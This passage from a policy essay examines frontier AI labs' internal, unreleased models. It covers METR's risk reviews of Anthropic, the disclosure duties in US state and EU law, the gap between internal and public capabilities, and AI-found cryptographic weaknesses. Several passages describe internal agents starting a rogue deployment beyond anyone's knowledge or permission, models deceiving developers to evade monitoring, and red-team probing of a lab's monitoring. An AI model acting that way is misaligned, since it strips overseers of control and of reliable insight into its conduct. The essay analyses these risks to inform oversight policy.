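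An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic earns its money by selling models, so it has a commercial interest in that answer, but the answer is hard to dispute on loss of control. Withholding a model from customers does not make it easier for staff to contain, and the model may have more permissions inside the lab than any customer would give it. The answer is weaker on misuse, because keeping a model internal stops criminals from asking it for help unless they steal it or an employee lets them in.

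Mowshowitz reports in *AI #181* that in August OpenAI rated its unreleased model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity but still planned to release it widely. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, which calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. Safeguards during development can protect people from an internal model, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

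### What METR could examine

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first assessment of the risks of internal AI use to cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the full reasoning traces, and told it how they used and monitored AI. Because METR assessed each company's overall use of AI and plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, its assessments can cover a model that its developer never releases.

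METR examined whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could already, for example, recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

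The companies took part on generous terms that let them redact private information and withdraw without METR telling the public. METR, which needs the companies' goodwill to get access again, also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to the main findings.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered only Anthropic. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The risk report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including one called Model 2, which only Anthropic used and which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

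Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the models probably lacked the ability to do serious harm in secret, training had probably not given them severe hidden misalignment, and monitoring would probably have stopped much of the harm that remained. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

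Some examples appeared only in the internal version of the report, and they led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review's main reason for confidence also weakens with each new model. The review came out 97 days after the date the risk report covers, and by then Anthropic had released stronger models. In May, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, agreeing with a conclusion about automated research but finding the evidence inadequate.

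Anthropic then let METR see much more. From 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information but gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published this finding even though it is awkward for Anthropic.

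Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not do this job properly because it has only about 35 employees, shares a research centre with some AI lab staff, and accepts free use of the labs' models although it refuses cash. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The November findings suggest that METR will criticise Anthropic despite these ties, but it can only report a danger, not order Anthropic to stop.

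### What the law requires

Governments have that kind of authority over some products, but lawmakers wrote most AI laws with public release in mind. Kwon and Casper's January analysis covers the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties that bear on internal use | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
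| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, risk summaries every three months, serious incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework, and state officials see the summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus registration of developers | The public sees the framework, and an office in the financial regulator sees the rest |
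| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Safety framework, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office |

California and New York define deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. Both laws still require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally.

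Neither law defines "extensively". A lab could let 200 researchers use a model for two months, call it testing, and argue that the duty had not yet begun. The quarterly summaries make this harder to hide, but they contain the company's conclusions without the underlying data. Neither state has an independent way to check those conclusions. New York's register will show regulators which companies build frontier models, but not which models those companies run internally.

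Companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. Suppose a lab treats a change as significant if it improves the model by at least 10 percent, and makes 60 changes in a quarter that each improve it by 2 percent. No single change meets the threshold, but together they make the model about 3.3 times as good (1.02⁶⁰) by the lab's measure. The next quarterly summary may mention this, but by then staff will have been using the stronger model for weeks.

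Reporting deadlines do little when nobody has noticed the incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it, so the seven months Anthropic took to notice the January case would not have violated the law. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some other cases, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

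When only staff can use a model, employees may be the best source of warnings. California protects those who work on the risk of critical incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's law has no such protection. An engineer who sees a problem but doesn't work on safety may not be protected in California either.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, by which time the models will have changed a great deal. Auditors will learn more about internal use if they can examine internal models and logs as well as company documents.

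The EU's rules reach further in principle. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a lab that uses AI to develop commercial models could not claim the exemption. But the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. The Act's preamble says that building a model into a working system can count as placing it on the market, even if the company uses the system only internally. As of January, nobody had tested how far this goes. If such use does not count, regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

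These laws also don't specify how strict a company's own framework must be. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also lets a company relax its rules when following them becomes expensive.

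### Amodei's proposals

Amodei opposes a general pause but has proposed stricter rules for every frontier lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

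Unlike any of the state laws, the waiting period would restrict internal use directly. A 90-day wait would also roughly match the quarterly reporting cycle, so regulators would usually receive a summary of the risks before the model began work on its successor, though with a 60-day wait they often would not. The waiting period's effectiveness would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger", since a lab could try to stay below the limit by making many small improvements.

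Anthropic had proposed less demanding rules in a draft bill that leaked in October. It would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Proving that would be especially hard in the case of an internal model, because the developer would hold most of the evidence. Calvin also objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law. David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Large labs could afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but a waiting period would also slow Anthropic's own research.

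### Telling regulators without telling rivals

A safety report is of little use to rivals who want to distill a withheld model, because distillation needs the model's answers and the report contains few or none. For example, a rival can't train a student model on a statement that agents work for eight hours without supervision. A company that withholds a model to prevent copying will still worry about disclosure, because it can show rivals which methods work or how much computing power the company uses for research. Charnock and colleagues consider these risks for each kind of information.

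| Information | What an overseer learns | What it could give away | How to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing that internal models use | How fast the lab is automating its research | Research strategy, and a reason for rivals to speed up | Rough figures in public, details in confidence |
| Tasks, and how long agents work alone | How large an accident could be | Valuable ways of working | General summary in public, details in confidence |
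| Safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Whether monitoring would catch a bad agent | Weak points that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit | Redacted version in public, details in confidence |
| Banned uses and staff rules | Whether the lab has planned for known dangers | Mostly embarrassing gaps | Largely in public |

Under one proposal, a lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changes significantly. Companies unwilling to answer every question could start with four: which bad behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards they use, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last answer could be a single percentage. An overseer could learn a lot from it about how much control people have over training, and it would be of little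 use to rivals.

Companies have already published some facts of this kind without obvious harm. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. That figure may have encouraged rivals to automate their own research, but it contained no information about how to do so.

The conflict becomes serious when wider access exposes a reviewer to more confidential information, as it did in the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". For the October review, Anthropic had redacted nothing, but METR had seen only one document.

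This is evidence against Toner's view, described earlier, that data on automated research overlap very little with trade secrets. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic decided what counted as sensitive and may have been too cautious, and outsiders cannot see what it removed. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

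Confidential reporting avoids much of this conflict because a regulator could see the redacted evidence while rivals saw only a summary. It can also improve safety directly. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Publishing the details before Anthropic had fixed those weaknesses would have helped anyone trying to evade the monitoring.

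Secrecy also has drawbacks. Officials may leak a report or lose it to hackers, and the danger grows as more agencies receive it. California's officials, for instance, can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The public also cannot tell whether a regulator has understood a confidential report or acted on it. A company may ask for secrecy because it fears embarrassment rather than competition, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which.

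Regulators could reduce the problem by deciding what a company may redact, instead of leaving the choice to the company. They could also use evaluators embedded in the lab to check each quarterly summary against the lab's own records. METR's staff already have much of the access they would need to do this at Anthropic, but no law requires Anthropic to let them stay or other labs to admit them.

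## What the public and governments know when the best models stay inside

Some regulators may see confidential reports on a withheld model, but voters, most legislators and most foreign governments have to judge its abilities from outside. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model inside the labs and the best one that anyone can use. It can be measured as the number of months between when staff first use a model and when it goes on sale.

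### How long labs have kept models to themselves

Companies rarely publish the first date, so outsiders piece it together from technical reports, interviews and leaks. The dates for the first three models below come from Stix and colleagues. The dates for o1 and the internal date for Mythos come from *How useful is the information you get*, Buck's post for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

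| Model | First known internal date | When the public got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Anthropic model that an employee called as capable as ChatGPT | May 2022 | ChatGPT itself came out in November 2022 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | Over a year |
| OpenAI's o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
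| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | By April 2025 | Still unreleased in January 2026 | At least 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About March 2026 | Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June 2026 | 3 months |
| The Claude model behind the Riemann proof | By November 2026 | Still unreleased in early December 2026 | At least 2 weeks |

These figures are less precise than they look, because the starting date can mean different things. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 six months before its release, but Buck counts from the end of its initial training and gets about seven months. The ten months for o1 start in November 2023, when people outside OpenAI knew the project as Q*. OpenAI may not have had anything like the model it later sold by then.

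The list also leaves out any model that a company never mentioned. Suppose a lab builds five models, releases four of them after one, two, two and three months, and still hasn't released the fifth after twelve. Someone who knew only about the released models would calculate an average delay of two months. With the fifth included, the average is already four months and still rising. Outsiders also can't always match an internal model to a product. For example, customers can't tell from the name "Model 2" in METR's October review which later Claude that model became, if any.

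Buck also tried to measure the gap by asking how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a frontier company. Buck estimated about 2.5 months, and the median answer from company staff Buck asked was similar. The estimate is for a safety researcher with many friends in the industry, so most legislators are probably further behind. It covers more than knowledge of new abilities, and Buck thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave and how they react to signs of misalignment.

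When Buck wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos. Competition had by then shortened release delays, and OpenAI could no longer risk keeping a leading model to itself for seven months. But Buck expects the delays to grow again if one company's models speed up its research so much that it no longer fears being overtaken.

### Why a short delay can hide a lot of progress

If progress speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even if the delay stays the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many test results into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That suggests progress of roughly 2 points a month.

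If a lab keeps a model internal for three months at that pace, its staff have a model about 6 points ahead of the public's. If the lab's research then runs twice as fast, the same delay creates a 12-point gap, one and a half times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap also understates how far open-weight developers are behind the labs, because its index compares only models that outsiders can test. If the labs' internal models are three months ahead of their public ones, the real gap is about seven months. But Epoch and other outsiders cannot check that three-month figure, because they have no access to the internal models.

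### Signals that disappear and signals that remain

Without a release, outsiders lose most of the evidence they normally use to judge a model.

| Lost signal | What it normally shows | What may replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmarks | How the model compares with others on the same test | The developer's own scores, if it publishes them |
| Price and sales | What the model costs to run and what its work is worth | The company's total spending on research |
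| User reports | Failures and uses that nobody planned | Leaks, and incidents with outside victims |
| Effects on jobs | Which work the model can take over, and how fast | Changes in the lab's own hiring |

Losing evidence of how AI affects jobs could matter most to voters. Suppose a withheld model can do most of a bookkeeper's work. Firms can't buy it, so they keep hiring bookkeepers and the employment statistics look normal. If the lab starts selling the model a year later, bookkeepers and their governments will have had none of the warning that a series of weaker models would have provided.

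The remaining signals are harder to interpret. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, show how much computing power it expects to need, but not how much of it will run models that customers never see. A lab that stops hiring researchers may have automated their work or may be short of money.

Employees are a better source, at least for now. Accounts like those Mills collected show that the unreleased models are well ahead, but they can't replace test scores. People worried enough to talk to a reporter also may not be typical of the staff. Buck expects this kind of gossip to stop just when AI progress is fastest.

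Releasing a product does not always restore the lost information. Mills says some insiders would keep frontier models inside the top companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could see what these products do, but might not know which model a product uses or how much of the work that model did. Buck makes the same point about research and coding tools already on sale, and notes that companies have a reason to prefer them because finished applications earn higher margins.

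### Publishing the proof and keeping the model

A lab can reveal a lot about a model through its mathematical results without letting anyone use it. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has also helped prove results on hundreds of mathematical problems.

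Readers can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. The Riemann proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. A proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a company's self-reported benchmark score. A proof also gives rivals little to copy, since it leaves out the failed attempts.

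A proof shows what a model achieved at its best, and the lab decides which achievements to publish. A lab that publishes 300 proofs could have a model that solved 75 percent of 400 problems or 1 percent of 30,000, and readers couldn't tell which from the proofs. The proofs also don't show how much the attempts cost or how much a mathematician guided the model, and both matter to anyone trying to predict what the model could do in a bank or a hospital.

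People will also guess at what else such a model can do. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in late November that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem with large implications for encryption. Within days, it emerged that unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption, though of a different kind.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

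Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Some widely used systems, for example, rely on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. A better method of solving such a problem weakens every system built on that problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this sort while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

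The US government knew about the weaknesses before the public did. The companies say they reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, which they place only "in recent months," so outsiders can't work out how much earlier the government knew.

The public learned in stages, over a confusing week:

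1. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers said it was impractical.
2. On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, the American agency that both breaks and protects codes, called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, in a separate statement, it and two other government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.
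3. On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery behind the NSA's warning was new, valid and unrelated to Monday's research.
4. On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made it.

Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. One US official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food.

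*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber centre learned of the discovery from the US government through classified channels. The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the NSA. Countries without such close intelligence ties to the United States may have had only the public statements.

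The companies' plans may be more informative than those statements. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, three and a half years later. The companies may know something that makes them more worried, or they may be able to change their systems faster than a government can. A hospital deciding how soon to pay for new encryption cannot tell which.

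Still, secrecy did less harm here than it might have elsewhere, because the remedy is to adopt existing standards, and a bank can start doing so without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the method would have helped attackers immediately. Naming the algorithms would have been riskier than saying nothing, but it would have let organisations replace their weakest systems first.

### What labs have agreed to tell governments

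The companies' early report on cryptography was voluntary, as are the main American arrangements for advance notice. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that President Trump's June order, which created the 30-day early-access scheme, gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. But the government has other powers, and that month it used export controls against Fable and Mythos.

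On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to allies because an arrangement they have never seen could limit what an American company may show them.

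The order asks companies for previews of powerful models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A lab that never plans to release a model could reasonably conclude that the request does not apply, and this gap matters more as labs withhold more models. The framework may address this, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

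The White House Accord of 29 September could reach internal models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

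- By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

An auditor could examine a model that customers never see. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines that do exist requires a company to tell the public, or a foreign government, what its unreleased models can do. State and EU reporting duties, described earlier, fill only part of this gap.

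Britain has one direct source of information, its AI Security Institute, which formed its own view of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by testing them. But Britain's cyber agency had to rely on its American partner for information about the cryptographic weaknesses.

### How forecasters deal with models they cannot see

People who forecast AI progress used to rely mostly on tests of public models. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' own software engineers as evidence. They preferred the evidence from the engineers' speed-up.

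They assume that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra speed doubles every six months. After t months the speed-up is

1 + 0.5 × 2^(t/6)

so in 18 months engineers would be 5 times as fast. The method can work even if a lab stops selling models, as long as someone inside reports the speed-up truthfully. Forecasts from revenue would fail, because a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly.

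The August update barely changed the group's forecasts, but a single report from inside Anthropic changed them a great deal less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

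That figure is close to the result of attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share were still 80 percent, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4 times, a range that includes both modest and dramatic changes.

The 1.7 refers to overall progress, which Lifland and colleagues stress is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Faster staff may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The 1.7 is easy to confuse with the fourfold gain in staff productivity that Anthropic had reported with Mythos Preview.

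The group now expects what it calls a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. The group's methods give these dates:

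| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

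The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several depend on METR's estimate or on self-reports from staff and companies. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates would move later together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling might contain errors and that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also want a pause in frontier development, which gives them a reason to emphasise alarming evidence. However, their own earlier model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

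Anthropic's redactions also prevent readers from fully checking the starting point. METR has no comparable public estimate for OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had not given METR access, the forecasters would probably still be using numbers close to their August ones, whatever was happening inside the company.

### Secrecy and time to prepare

The main case for secrecy is that visible progress makes rivals work harder. A lab that announces a breakthrough shows competitors that a method works and is worth paying to reproduce. OpenAI kept its early work on reasoning models secret. It released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, so the timing is only weak evidence that o1 prompted R1. Stix and colleagues suggest that labs might stop sharing information about their best systems partly to make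 the race less intense.

However, secrecy may hide models from the public better than from rivals. Buck says that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and often hears the best gossip about one company from friends at another. Legislators do not have these contacts. State-backed spies may learn even more than rival companies do. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that internal models are tempting targets for foreign adversaries. Governments cannot help protect models they do not know about, and the paper also warns that the most capable systems could become invisible to policymakers and the public.

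The AI companies' statement on cryptography gives a reason to warn people early. It notes that there are research labs outside America, so someone else may find the same weaknesses. Keeping quiet certainly delays defenders, but it may not delay a determined attacker at all.

Preparation also takes time. Suppose a lab's staff start using a model in January, the lab starts selling it in July, and a legislature needs nine months to pass a law on the work it affects. If legislators hear about the model in January, the law is ready in October, three months after the model goes on sale. If they first hear in July, the law is ready the following April, a delay equal to the six months when only the lab's staff had the model.

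Legislators could get notice of an internal model's abilities without learning how the lab built it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is one number with a wide range around it, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it. A lab could also publish scores on standard tests a few weeks after staff start using a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Legislators could compare those scores with public models' results, and an outside tester could confirm the lab's scores without releasing the model's answers.

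Warnings about particular dangers need more care, because a vague one can cause the sort of confusion that followed the NSA's announcement and a detailed one can help an attacker. Officials can give more detail in confidence to the people who have to act, such as network operators and allied agencies. Voters would still need to know roughly how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. Buck warns that if AI research speeds up sharply, the public might get its say only after companies and governments have made irreversible decisions.
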